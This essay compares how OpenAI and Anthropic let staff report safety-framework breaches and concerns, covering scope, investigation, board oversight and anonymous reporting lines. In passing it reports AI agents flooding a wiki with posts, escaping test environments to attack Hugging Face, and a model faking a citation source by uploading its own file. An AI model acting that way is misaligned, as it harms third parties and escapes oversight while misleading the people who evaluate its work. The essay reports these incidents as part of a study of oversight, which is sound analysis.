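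The two policies differ most over dangerous behaviour that no rule mentions. Suppose testers find that a chatbot encourages distressed users, late in long conversations, to cut off contact with their families. In the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Testers there would therefore have to use the general forum or another internal route. At OpenAI, the same finding is clearly an AI Safety Concern. It is also better suited to a review than a dispute about thresholds is, because experts can try to reproduce the behaviour.

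Some concerns are about the lack of a good rule. According to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, OpenAI employees warned internally that the company was failing to alert the police when ChatGPT users described plans for violence. The account is second-hand, but it illustrates a concern that fits OpenAI's wider category and that a policy limited to violations would not cover.

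OpenAI's review is best suited to a release approved on poor data, because the reviewers must ask whether the decision makers had sufficient information. If an engineer can show that the testers never tried obvious techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, then the approval relied on a result that was too reassuring, and the reviewers have grounds to reopen it. The outcome depends largely on whether they take "sufficient" to cover the quality of the information as well as the amount. It also depends on who the subject experts are, since they may come from the team that produced the data. AIWI noted that OpenAI's text is unclear about whether the experts are internal or external.

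Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they approve a poor one, they have still followed the procedure. In 2024, however, Anthropic listed weak testing methods among the ways it had fallen short of the RSP's full requirements. An engineer who reports a poor assessment as a violation could cite that precedent, or argue that the company had broken its promise to make a significant effort, but the current wording gives her a weaker case. The yearly outside review of whether Anthropic follows the RSP would probably not help her either, since it covers procedure, not substantive outcomes.

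### When the company rewrites the rule

If a company lets staff report only breaches of its framework, every change to the framework changes what they can report. Until February 2026 Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Within weeks of the rewrite, Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this had implied a pause if the company could not put the safeguards in place, and that version 3.0 no longer contained that language. Anthropic now commits to delay only in a few situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but not pausing in those circumstances would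 not breach the framework, so staff could not report it under a policy that covers only breaches.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer learns in January 2026 that Anthropic is pressing ahead with a model whose safeguards fall short of the standard the RSP then requires. She has a clear report of noncompliance to make. If she spends two months collecting evidence while the work continues, she might find in March that the same conduct no longer breaks any rule. Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had.

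The old commitment was also looser than many readers thought. Its first version made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. An investigator who received the engineer's report in January could therefore have concluded that the exception applied.

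Under Anthropic's old RSP, a model crossed one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to produce an affirmative case, a documented argument that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

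Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and ended the duty to produce an affirmative case. An employee who disagreed with the company about Opus 4.6 could have reported on 23 February that it had to produce one, but from 24 February that rule no longer applied. The change mattered less than it might have because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what an affirmative case would have.

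It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff can still report a breach of a version of the RSP that the company has replaced. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to accept reports of potential noncompliance "with this policy", which most naturally means the version in force. A sensible investigator would presumably look into an earlier breach anyway, but the RSP does not require it.

Smaller amendments also reduce what staff can report as a violation. After the late tests in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing had made the tests worse. That may have been a good decision, but it meant that a similar delay would no longer count as a lapse. Until 8 July 2026, Anthropic had to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. From that date, it had to share them with at least 200 employees. Staff outside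 that group were no longer entitled to the full report, so they could not report being denied it as a violation. Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months.

Changing a rule openly is different from breaking it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. An engineer could report a change that skipped one of these steps, but not one that merely made the company's models more dangerous. The executive who receives her report by default also proposes the amendments and decides how to interpret the text, although she can choose a different recipient.

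Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it will not follow. They also record Anthropic's argument that the old thresholds gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one, because crossing could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. An investigator handling a noncompliance report about a threshold would have faced the same pressure. With less at stake, the company may find it easier to admit that an employee's report is correct, though the report would also achieve less.

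OpenAI's wider category is harder to narrow by rewriting company policy because it depends on possible harm. If OpenAI deleted a safeguard from the Preparedness Framework, an engineer could no longer report its absence as noncompliance, but she could still report that the absence endangered the public. She could do so anonymously and with the promise of protection. Her report would be unlikely to restore the safeguard, because the reviewers would probably conclude that the company had made a policy decision with the right people involved.

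### How wide the scope should be

The main advantage of a narrow scope is clarity. Anthropic promises to investigate noncompliance reports promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and notify the board if the breach also involves a material safety risk. Each step requires a standard to judge the report against. An investigator can confirm that a Risk Report came out a month late, but has no comparable way to confirm that a model is too dangerous.

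However, a narrow scope is only as clear as the rules behind it, and Anthropic has made its rules less specific. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. In the situations where it still commits to delay, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Reporting that this argument was weak would count as reporting noncompliance, but the investigator would then have to judge the safety case itself, which a narrow scope is meant to avoid.

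Supporters of a narrow scope also fear that a wide one would reopen every research dispute. Staff at a frontier developer can disagree about almost any test or launch, and if the losing side could always demand another review, decisions would take longer and a compliance team would have to referee technical arguments. OpenAI shares some of this worry and prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because resolving them takes a lot of context. It asks staff to escalate when discussion is not working, and its reviewers then check how the decision was made but do not remake it. These limits should keep the burden manageable, but they also make it easy to close a well-founded concern.

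It is also unfair to put someone through a misconduct inquiry for a reasonable judgment that a colleague would have made differently. This is the best defence of OpenAI's two procedures, since staff can raise a concern about a decision without accusing anyone. It doesn't justify sending accidental breaches of the framework to the procedure for such concerns, because an investigator can establish that a team missed a required test and also find that nobody deserves punishment.

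Much of what worries staff involves no rule violation. LawAI argues that an ideal whistleblower law would let people report all reasonable risks. AIWI counted sixteen cases over roughly a year in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. In one example from January 2026, engineers expressed concern internally about a Pentagon request that Anthropic remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. Staff can think such a request dangerous without believing that anyone has breached a safety framework. The sample probably overrepresents concerns that involve no violation, because people whose concerns fit an internal channel have less reason to contact a journalist.

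The company also writes the rules. Williams and Freund say that with the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Under a violations-only policy, staff can use the protected channel to report breaches of the rules but not to argue that the rules are inadequate. They can make that argument in other ways, such as in comments on Risk Reports, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a report. These are real checks, but an employee who is afraid to attach her name to a criticism can't easily use the first and has no direct control over the second.

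A narrow scope also forces the engineer to classify her concern before she knows the facts. When she sees an alarming result, she may not know whether it breaches the RSP, the compliance framework, the law or nothing at all, and she may stay silent if she thinks she has the wrong channel. Anthropic's route for informal questions reduces this problem for the RSP. A single channel for every kind of concern would remove it, because the recipients would classify the concern instead.

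Accepting a wide range of reports is not enough by itself, because a company can truthfully claim to accept a report while promising very little about what it will do with it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy explicitly covered both violations of its safety framework and credible concerns that break no rule. The text in force at the time had no explicit category for the second, and the text that followed sends accidental violations to a review that may never determine whether a violation occurred.

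OpenAI could fix the weakest part of its reporting scope by deleting the word "intentional" and moving Preparedness Framework noncompliance to the misconduct list, though its compliance team would then have to investigate some trivial delays. Anthropic could open its anonymous channel to safety concerns that involve no rule violation. It could also let staff report breaches of whichever version of the RSP applied at the time of the conduct. Adding this rule would take one sentence, and it would prevent a revision of the RSP from invalidating a report that an employee was still preparing.

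## Receiving, investigating and closing a report

Suppose the engineer finds that the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is weaker in the released product than in the version the company approved. Two days before launch, someone loosened its settings so that it would refuse fewer harmless questions, and nobody with authority approved this. She has a record of the change and the name of the account that made it, but she doesn't know whether a manager asked for the change.

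The filter is still loose when she finds this out. An ordinary incident ticket might get it reset within a day, but OpenAI's reporting procedures have no step for restoring a safeguard during an investigation. She should probably file both, since the ticket gets the filter fixed and the report gets someone to look into how an unapproved change reached the public. The quick fix may make her report seem less urgent, though, because the danger will have passed by the time anyone reads it.

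### Misconduct at OpenAI

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal department, security investigators or the Integrity Line. Anyone who receives a report they can't resolve is supposed to pass it to someone who can. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, while EU law would allow it a week.

The company then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report. A credible allegation that someone may have broken a law or policy goes to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or a group called Security Legal, and human resources often helps. Someone therefore has to judge whether the allegation is credible before anyone has gathered evidence. The engineer's record of the change should be enough to persuade them, but a report from a colleague who had only heard about the change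 might not be investigated.

The investigator would then compare the approved settings with the released ones, read the messages sent before the launch, and ask the person who changed the filter why. Because OpenAI lists only intentional violations of its own AI policies as misconduct, the finding may depend on what that person believed. If they thought the launch approval covered minor tuning, the investigator could find no misconduct even though the company released a weaker safeguard than it had approved. The sensible next step would be to pass the case to the people who review AI Safety Concerns, but OpenAI's procedure has no explicit step for this.

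In the stage OpenAI calls "Align", the investigator discusses the findings with human resources and then reports to "the appropriate manager", and the two agree on the outcome and any discipline. The company also considers whether to improve its policies and processes. The appropriate manager is presumably someone above the person who changed the filter. That manager will understand the work and have the authority to act, but may also have been pressing for an on-time launch. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator but doesn't mention a second check at this stage.

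OpenAI promises to update the engineer within 30 days of her report unless there are extenuating circumstances, though the investigation itself can last for months. It also promises to tell her when it has resolved the issue, and to be as open about the outcome as privacy and its legal obligations allow. She may therefore learn that the case is closed without learning what the investigator found.

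For certain kinds of report, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation. Its examples are reports of retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces. They don't include violations of AI safety policy, although someone who has just reported a colleague over a product launch also has an obvious reason to fear retaliation. Extending the check to her would take one short message.

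These commitments are much firmer than those in the October 2024 policy, under which people who gave their names might receive feedback "on a case-by-case basis". At that time, OpenAI also asked staff not to review or investigate concerns themselves, in case they compromised the company's investigation. The January 2026 text does not include this request, but it lists improper system access and mishandling of restricted data as misconduct, so employees must be careful where they look for details to make a vague report more specific.

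### Safety concerns at OpenAI

Compliance might treat the same report as an AI Safety Concern, for example because the change looks like a mistake. It would then work with subject experts to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise they can escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

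In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had consolidated all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve rotating one-year terms. The group is well placed to judge whether a looser filter is dangerous, but a complaint about a safeguard the group itself had recommended would be better sent to the board committee.

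The review suits the engineer's case in one respect, because the reviewers are looking for missing approvals and don't have to prove that anyone intended to break a rule. But if the executive who should have approved the change now looks at the data and approves it, Compliance can close the concern, because the right person has made the decision with sufficient information. Nobody would have to establish why the filter shipped without approval. In a misconduct investigation, the original breach would still count despite the late approval.

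OpenAI's deadlines apply only to misconduct, so the engineer would have to rely on SB 53's monthly updates for news of a safety review, if she is a covered employee. OpenAI also warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to the employee's satisfaction, because people can disagree about them in good faith. That is reasonable when the dispute is about how much risk to accept, but it is a poor reason to leave open whether someone approved a change, which is a question of fact.

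### A formal report at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the engineer would first have to decide whether to report formally. Anthropic now lets her ask informally before she decides, which is useful because she may not know whether slightly loosening one filter breaks the RSP's rule against weakening the safeguards on biological weapons. An experienced colleague might be able to tell her quickly.

At Anthropic, a formal report starts an investigation, while informal outreach does not. A case manager is in charge of moving the report along, and by default it goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). According to AI Productivity, co-founder Sam McCandlish held that post in 2024, and another co-founder, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, then took over. The RSO is a senior executive with other responsibilities and a large personal stake in the company. This position gives him the authority to get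 a filter reset, which a compliance officer might lack.

The RSO, who approves the company's risk assessments together with the chief executive, may be the wrong person to receive the engineer's report. If someone loosened the filter without his knowledge, he has good reason to find out how. If he agreed to it in a hurried conversation and never recorded his approval, her report is about him. The engineer doesn't know which happened, and the record of the change would look the same in either case.

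In the December 2025 version, Anthropic sent complaints about the RSO to its president, Daniela Amodei. An employee had described a similar arrangement in 2024, with her as the board's contact for such reports. One reader replied that they would want a board member other than her or her brother Dario, the chief executive, in case the concern involved him. The chief executive and the RSO approve risk assessments together, so a complaint about an approval would often involve both men and would go to Dario's sister.

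The revised policy lets the reporter choose another senior leader instead of the RSO. This is better because she can pick someone with no connection to the decision without accusing the RSO of anything. But senior leaders usually work for the chief executive, so the choice helps less if the complaint involves him. She also has to identify any conflict of interest herself, before anyone has investigated, whereas OpenAI does this when it assigns a misconduct report.

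Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports and prompt notice of confirmed breaches that involve a material safety risk. A loosened biological weapons filter could easily meet the standard for prompt notice, but only once someone had confirmed the breach and judged the risk to be material. If the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided that the change was harmless tuning, the directors might first hear of it in a quarterly update up to three months later. Requiring the RSO to send the board every dismissed report in full would guard against this, though directors would then have to read some trivial complaints.

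### Who decides, and who checks the decision

| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI Safety Concern | Anthropic, formal RSP report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Several teams, or the Integrity Line | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | The RSO, or another senior leader whom the reporter chooses |
| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? | Did the company fail to follow the RSP? |
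| Who answers it | An investigator, who then agrees the outcome with a manager | Compliance and subject experts | By default, the RSO |
| When directors hear | The Audit Committee may hear, depending on seriousness | The Safety and Security Committee hears if reviewers escalate | Quarterly, and promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk |
| Appeal | None | None | None |

OpenAI divides the work among more people, which makes it less likely that the person who receives and investigates a complaint will also be its subject, but harder to tell who is responsible for a report. An engineer at Anthropic knows which executive has her report and can ask him about it if he is slow to act.

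At OpenAI, Compliance manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern, brings in experts and communicates the outcome "to the extent appropriate". AIWI had worried about the legal team's heavy involvement under the previous policy and thought the new arrangement partly addressed the problem. A company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, and a finding that it released an unapproved safeguard could be used against it in court. Lawyers still need to take part when a report alleges a violation of SB 53, to work out whether the law requires the company to notify the state. It is safer for them to advise an investigator who makes the finding independently.

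OpenAI's Compliance staff work for the company, and its policy doesn't identify the executive they answer to. The policy designates Compliance as the impartial function that oversees reports from people protected by EU whistleblower law. This meets a legal requirement, but it doesn't show that Compliance could overrule an executive who wanted to keep a launch date. Compliance staff also depend on subject experts for technical judgments, and at a frontier developer many of the people who understand a particular filter will have helped build it.

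Neither company offers an appeal, so if an investigator decides that the loosened filter was harmless, the engineer has no right to have someone else review that decision. She could send the report to another recipient (at Anthropic, a different senior leader), perhaps with new evidence, but that person could reasonably defer to the first finding. A narrow right of appeal could let her ask one board member, or an outside reviewer whom the board appoints, to check whether the investigator looked at the relevant evidence and answered her allegation, without reopening every technical argument. An anonymous reporter could make the same request through the reporting line.

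### OpenAI's separate procedure for model misbehaviour

Since September 2026 OpenAI has had another internal route for incidents in which a model does something its developers did not intend. The company created it after failing to disclose one such incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, including a German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said this was because the activity was not a security incident and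 resembled behaviour it had already reported.

OpenAI had promised criteria for unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security breach. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of past incidents. Any employee may flag an incident to the safety and alignment teams and ask them to consider making it public. This starts a process with a deadline for each step, according to the company statement in Outlook India's *You Are Freed*. Technical staff then work out what happened, what remains uncertain, which facts OpenAI can share, and whether it must privately warn anyone outside the company before publishing.

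Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- Incidents that need little further work are ready for disclosure, and OpenAI aims to publish them within six business days.
- Incidents that need some technical review go to a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days.
- Complex incidents, especially those that affect third parties, go to a larger investigation, which has no fixed timetable.

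One of the six reports concerned an October 2025 test of how well a model cited public data. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and cited the file. OpenAI disclosed this about eleven months later. Under the 12-day target, it could have done so before the end of November 2025. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

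The framework will make the least difference in the most serious cases. OpenAI says its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July would have gone to the larger investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). When an incident affects a third party, the company's security and legal obligations take precedence over the framework. There are good reasons for this, since publishing details of a newly discovered software flaw could help other attackers. OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, but it sets no deadline that staff could cite if they think it is delaying too long.

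OpenAI employees can ask for disclosure but can't compel it. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether an incident needs further investigation, the Indian Express reported, and disputes go to the company's leadership. Executives will therefore settle disputes over publishing incidents that embarrass them. OpenAI also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, which suggests that the current criteria leave a good deal to judgment.

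Still, the framework lets the engineer ask whether the public should know, and the investigators must consider her request. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, she can expect at most a private message about the outcome.

It would not cover her loosened filter, because a model that gives a user dangerous information on request has done what the user asked, and the mistake was made by a person. Suppose instead that someone had switched off a monitor and an agent had then posted internal files online. The framework would cover the agent's behaviour, but the decision to switch off the monitor would still be a matter for Compliance. She would need to make two reports to be sure that the company examined both.

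### Where handling breaks down

OpenAI's warning about vague reports is fair, since nobody can investigate a bare claim that a team is cutting corners on safety. But the most worrying reports may be vague. A junior employee may have overheard that somebody relaxed a filter without knowing which filter or when. An investigator with access to the launch records could find out in an afternoon, but has no obligation to do so if the report seems too thin. A better rule would require investigators to check the obvious records and ask the reporter at least one question before closing a report for vagueness. OpenAI can question even anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line.

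A concern raised informally can get lost even when everyone acts in good faith. If Anthropic's engineer asks a colleague whether the new settings might breach the RSP, the colleague may not know that the settings lack approval and may reply that they're probably fine. The engineer may then drop the matter, and no case manager will see it. OpenAI is open to the same problem because it prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first. Its managers are supposed to escalate issues promptly, but a manager who believes he has settled the question won't see anything to escalate.

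*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation, described emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols. Months later, its models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

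The newspaper saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly sent a warning. It is harder to tell whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. The headline is slightly misleading, because the employees did get an answer, which was no. That is more troubling for OpenAI's procedure than if they had been ignored. If the two employees had gone to Compliance, the reviewers would have found that top executives made the decision knowing about the warning, and could have closed the concern as a business decision. The employees' best chance would have been a reviewer who insisted on sending the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee anyway.

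OpenAI can act much faster when it suspects its own staff. Its security team suspected three safety researchers of leaking information about model designs to an outside researcher and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI dismissed them a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute the company's reasons and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. thezvi noted in the commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also referred to a further breach of trust, without making clear whether it had told the researchers what that was.

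The same researchers had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that might make AI systems harder to understand or control. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's policy sends a suspected leak to a misconduct investigation but lets reviewers close a concern about model design as a policy decision. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because it is easier to establish who sent a message than whether a design is dangerous. Even so, staff who see both procedures could reasonably conclude that the company takes leaks more seriously than concerns about model design.

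Silence has a similar effect. If the engineer hears nothing after the first acknowledgement, she can't tell whether the investigator dismissed her report, is still working on it, or fixed the problem weeks ago. She may give up, or take her evidence to someone outside the company who knows less about the filter. A closing message could prevent much of this by stating what the investigator examined, what they concluded and what the company changed. OpenAI could usually send one without naming anyone, since the state of a filter, unlike a colleague's discipline, is not a private matter.

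The last failure is that a confirmed breach can go uncorrected even after everyone has done their job. Suppose OpenAI's investigator confirms that somebody loosened the filter without approval. The manager agrees to a reprimand, and the company considers improving its release process. OpenAI does not promise to restore the filter or to make one person responsible for preventing the next unapproved change. Anthropic's commitment is better here because the company promises to correct confirmed noncompliance. But Anthropic could do so by lowering the written standard to match the weaker filter, if it follows its procedure for amending the RSP. An investigator could prevent this by recording the approved settings in the finding and keeping the case open until the released product matches them.

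## How an anonymous reporting line works and what it promises

The engineer who found the loosened filter may be willing to report it only if she can stay anonymous. At OpenAI and Anthropic, she would use a reporting line. Before she trusts it, she needs to know what it records about her and exactly what the company has promised.

OpenAI doesn't name the vendor behind its Integrity Line, but the line's web address is on the domain of a product from EQS Group, a German compliance software company. Meta's line is on the same domain, according to links in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic named Navex as its vendor in its December 2025 policy but redacted the name in the 2026 version. Anthropic may have wanted to discourage nuisance reports or attacks on the platform, but the redaction also makes it harder for outsiders to compare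 the company's promises with the vendor's documentation.

### From the form to the mailbox

The engineer opens a web page that the vendor hosts outside her employer's network. An Anthropic employee said in 2024 that anyone could open the link to the company's platform, so staff could use it from a personal device or after leaving. The engineer describes what she saw and can attach documents, such as her record of the change to the filter.

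EQS says its platform encrypts each report with one key and decrypts it with another, which only the customer holds. EQS therefore can't read the reports on the server it runs, and the customer, which can read them, doesn't run the server. The reporter's anonymity depends on this separation, because neither party should have both the text of a report and the connection records.

EQS also says it never stores IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet), locations or details of the reporter's device. A web server has to receive an IP address to send a page back, so EQS is promising only not to keep the address. EQS Group's *Security* describes a firewall that blocks suspicious traffic. Firewalls often keep their own logs, so an auditor should check that the promise covers them.

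EQS also says it can't access reports at any time, but it advertises AI tools that summarise them and transcribe speech. To summarise a report, a tool must process its readable text somewhere. This may happen under the customer's control, but a cautious customer would ask whether it does.

After submitting the report, the engineer gets a random password for a private mailbox, and some lines also give her a case number. If she loses these, nobody can send her new ones, because nobody knows who she is. The electronics company Rohde & Schwarz, another EQS customer, recommends the mailbox but leaves the choice to the reporter. A reporter without a mailbox can't answer questions or receive the monthly updates that California requires.

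EQS routes the report to caseworkers responsible for the relevant country and type of complaint. They log in with two-factor authentication and see what she wrote and attached, but not her IP address. If they want to know which account changed the filter, they leave the question in the mailbox, where she will see it only if she remembers to log in. The exchange can continue for months, and EQS says outside experts can join it.

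OpenAI's line also takes spoken reports. A caseworker might recognise the reporter's voice from a recording, but not from a transcript. OpenAI does not say in its policy whether caseworkers receive recordings or transcripts, so a written report is safer.

### What the two companies promise

A company can promise that it won't try to identify an anonymous reporter, that its reporting system gives it no means of identifying her, or that nobody could identify her from any source, including the company's other records and her colleagues' memories. An engineer who hears only that a line is "anonymous" may assume that the company is making the last promise.

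In October 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from using any source to try to identify someone who had reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. This protection depended on staff following the rule.

The main text of the January 2026 policy does not contain this ban. Instead, OpenAI tells anonymous reporters that "we have no way to access the metadata" to determine their identity. Metadata is information about a message, such as where someone sent it from, rather than its contents. OpenAI also says that it may ask reporters for more information or invite them to a meeting, but only through the line, and that they can refuse.

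The new promise is better in one respect. If OpenAI really can't get the metadata, the reporter doesn't have to rely on anyone's restraint. But the promise covers only metadata. A manager could still try to identify the reporter by comparing the report with a list of people who had recently opened the filter's settings. The 2024 text prohibited this kind of search, and the 2026 policy doesn't, although its ban on retaliation would limit what the manager did with the name. OpenAI could easily make both promises.

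Anthropic says it cannot unmask an anonymous reporter and that it tests the line periodically. Its guarantee of anonymity, like OpenAI's, covers only what the company can find out through the reporting tool. This limit is honest, because no employer could truthfully promise that logs, the contents of a report or its writing style would never identify the author.

So neither company promises that the reporter can't be identified. Rohde & Schwarz comes closer to telling its staff this when it advises those who want complete anonymity to open the link from somewhere neutral. OpenAI's policy doesn't include this advice, though it would help the engineer more than another assurance about metadata.

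Outside ratings of these reporting lines are inconclusive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 out of 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, and xAI 5. Anthropic had not yet published its policy, so its score must have been based largely on the company's own account. In a survey by the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the strongest answer available, that they protect anonymous reports by technical means and promise confidentiality to people who give their names. xAI said it allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect them.

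### Email, managers, Slack and the line

| Route | What the reporter can expect |
|---|---|
| Reporting line, without a name | Anonymity within the system |
| Reporting line, with a name | Confidentiality |
| Email to compliance or another official recipient | Confidentiality |
| Conversation with a manager | Confidentiality, if the manager treats it as a report |
| Private Slack message to an official recipient | Confidentiality at most |
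| Post in an open Slack channel | Neither |

In 2024, the Anthropic employee who described the line said they would normally raise a concern about RSP noncompliance on Slack, usually in a public channel. That may be the quickest way to get a mistake fixed, and it suggests that this employee, at least, was not afraid to speak up. But someone who posts a concern publicly can't make it anonymous later, because hundreds of colleagues may have already seen it.

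Ordinary discussion, which OpenAI prefers for safety concerns, can also undermine a reporter's anonymity. If the engineer argues in a launch meeting that the filter is too loose, gets nowhere and then files an anonymous report, her colleagues will probably guess who wrote it. If she thinks she may need anonymity, she should use the line before raising the issue openly.

Confidentiality also varies by country. OpenAI promises all staff that it will share what they report, including names, only with people who need to know. In EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, it also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. This covers information from which others could deduce her identity, so an investigator could not tell a manager that the report came from "someone on the night shift" if only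 one person works nights. An engineer in San Francisco has no equivalent written promise. In South Korea, OpenAI warns that it may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment.

Even a careful recipient of a report may have to consult an expert who works with the reporter. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it can consult its own AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, including hiding details of the case where necessary. These safeguards are sensible, but an expert who knows too little about the case may give a poor answer.

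### What would make anonymity verifiable

The Right to Warn signatories wanted anonymity that staff could check. Almost everything the engineer knows about her company's line comes from the company or a vendor it pays. An outside audit, published logging settings or a cryptographic proof could each reduce how much she has to take on trust.

EQS says that the accounting firm PwC audited its Integrity Line platform under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks on matters other than financial accounts, and issued both Type I and Type II reports. A Type I report normally covers whether a company has designed its controls well, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of time. EQS also pays outside testers to try to break into the platform every year.

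These are real checks on the vendor, but they show less about the line the engineer would use. PwC examined how well personal data is protected on a platform whose settings each customer can adjust. It didn't check how OpenAI has set up its own line, or whether OpenAI's other systems record who visits it. Break-in tests show whether an outsider could steal reports, but the engineer is more worried about insiders. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it assessed 0 out of 10 for independent certification of their whistleblowing systems.

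Anthropic's periodic tests are welcome, but they are run by the employer that reporters want to hide from. In its December 2025 policy, Anthropic also committed to "internal and external reviews" of its compliance. AIWI welcomed this but had no details of what the reviewers would examine. A useful external review would have a few volunteers file dummy reports from their normal work laptops. The reviewer would then try to identify them, first using only the reporting system and then using all the data the company holds. The first attempt would test what the companies promise now, and the second would show staff how much protection they have outside the reporting system.

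A company could also publish the line's logging settings, listing every item the system records, how long it keeps each one and who can read it. It would also show what a caseworker sees on opening a report. OpenAI's policy contains no such list. All eight companies scored 0 for a policy on keeping and deleting reports, and EQS keeps backups for several years. How long reports are kept matters to a reporter who puts an identifying detail in her first message and regrets it the next day.

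The closest existing model is probably SecureDrop, open-source software that newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources. Specialists can read its code and documentation to check what it records. Sources connect through Tor, a network that hides their IP address, so the newsroom's server never receives it. But a source can't be certain that a particular newsroom runs the published code unmodified.

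If anyone can open the reporting form, the company can't tell whether an anonymous writer works there. Requiring a company login would solve this but would also reveal who the writer is. Cryptography addresses this problem by letting employees prove they work at the company without identifying themselves.

Ring signatures, introduced in 2001, can prove that someone belongs to a group without revealing which member she is. Each employee has a private key, which only she holds, and a matching public key in a company directory. The engineer signs her report using her private key and, say, 2,000 public keys from the directory, including her own. The other employees don't have to do anything. Anyone can check that the signature came from one of those 2,000 employees, but someone who has only the signature has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing which one. Some versions add a tag that is the same each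 time one person signs, so that a single employee can't pose as ten.

A ring signature can't hide what the report contains. If the contents narrow the possible authors to four people, the chance of guessing correctly rises to 1 in 4, however large the directory is. The engineer also has to check that the company gave everyone the same directory, because a list of only her own team would hide her among far fewer people. There is no public sign that any frontier developer offers its staff such a system. A company that wanted one would probably have to build it with its vendor, and for most reports an outside audit would do more good for less effort.

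### What anonymity costs

Little evidence about anonymous reports bears on these lines, and some of it comes from companies that sell them. EQS Group's *Gategroup Transforms Whistleblowing Culture with EQS Integrity Line* describes the line that Gategroup, an airline caterer, used before it switched to EQS. Logging in was so cumbersome that reporters often never returned after their first message, so investigators couldn't ask them for missing details. Many recorded phone messages were inaudible. EQS had an obvious interest in making its competitor look bad, but losing contact with reporters is a plausible problem for any line that they must remember to log in to.

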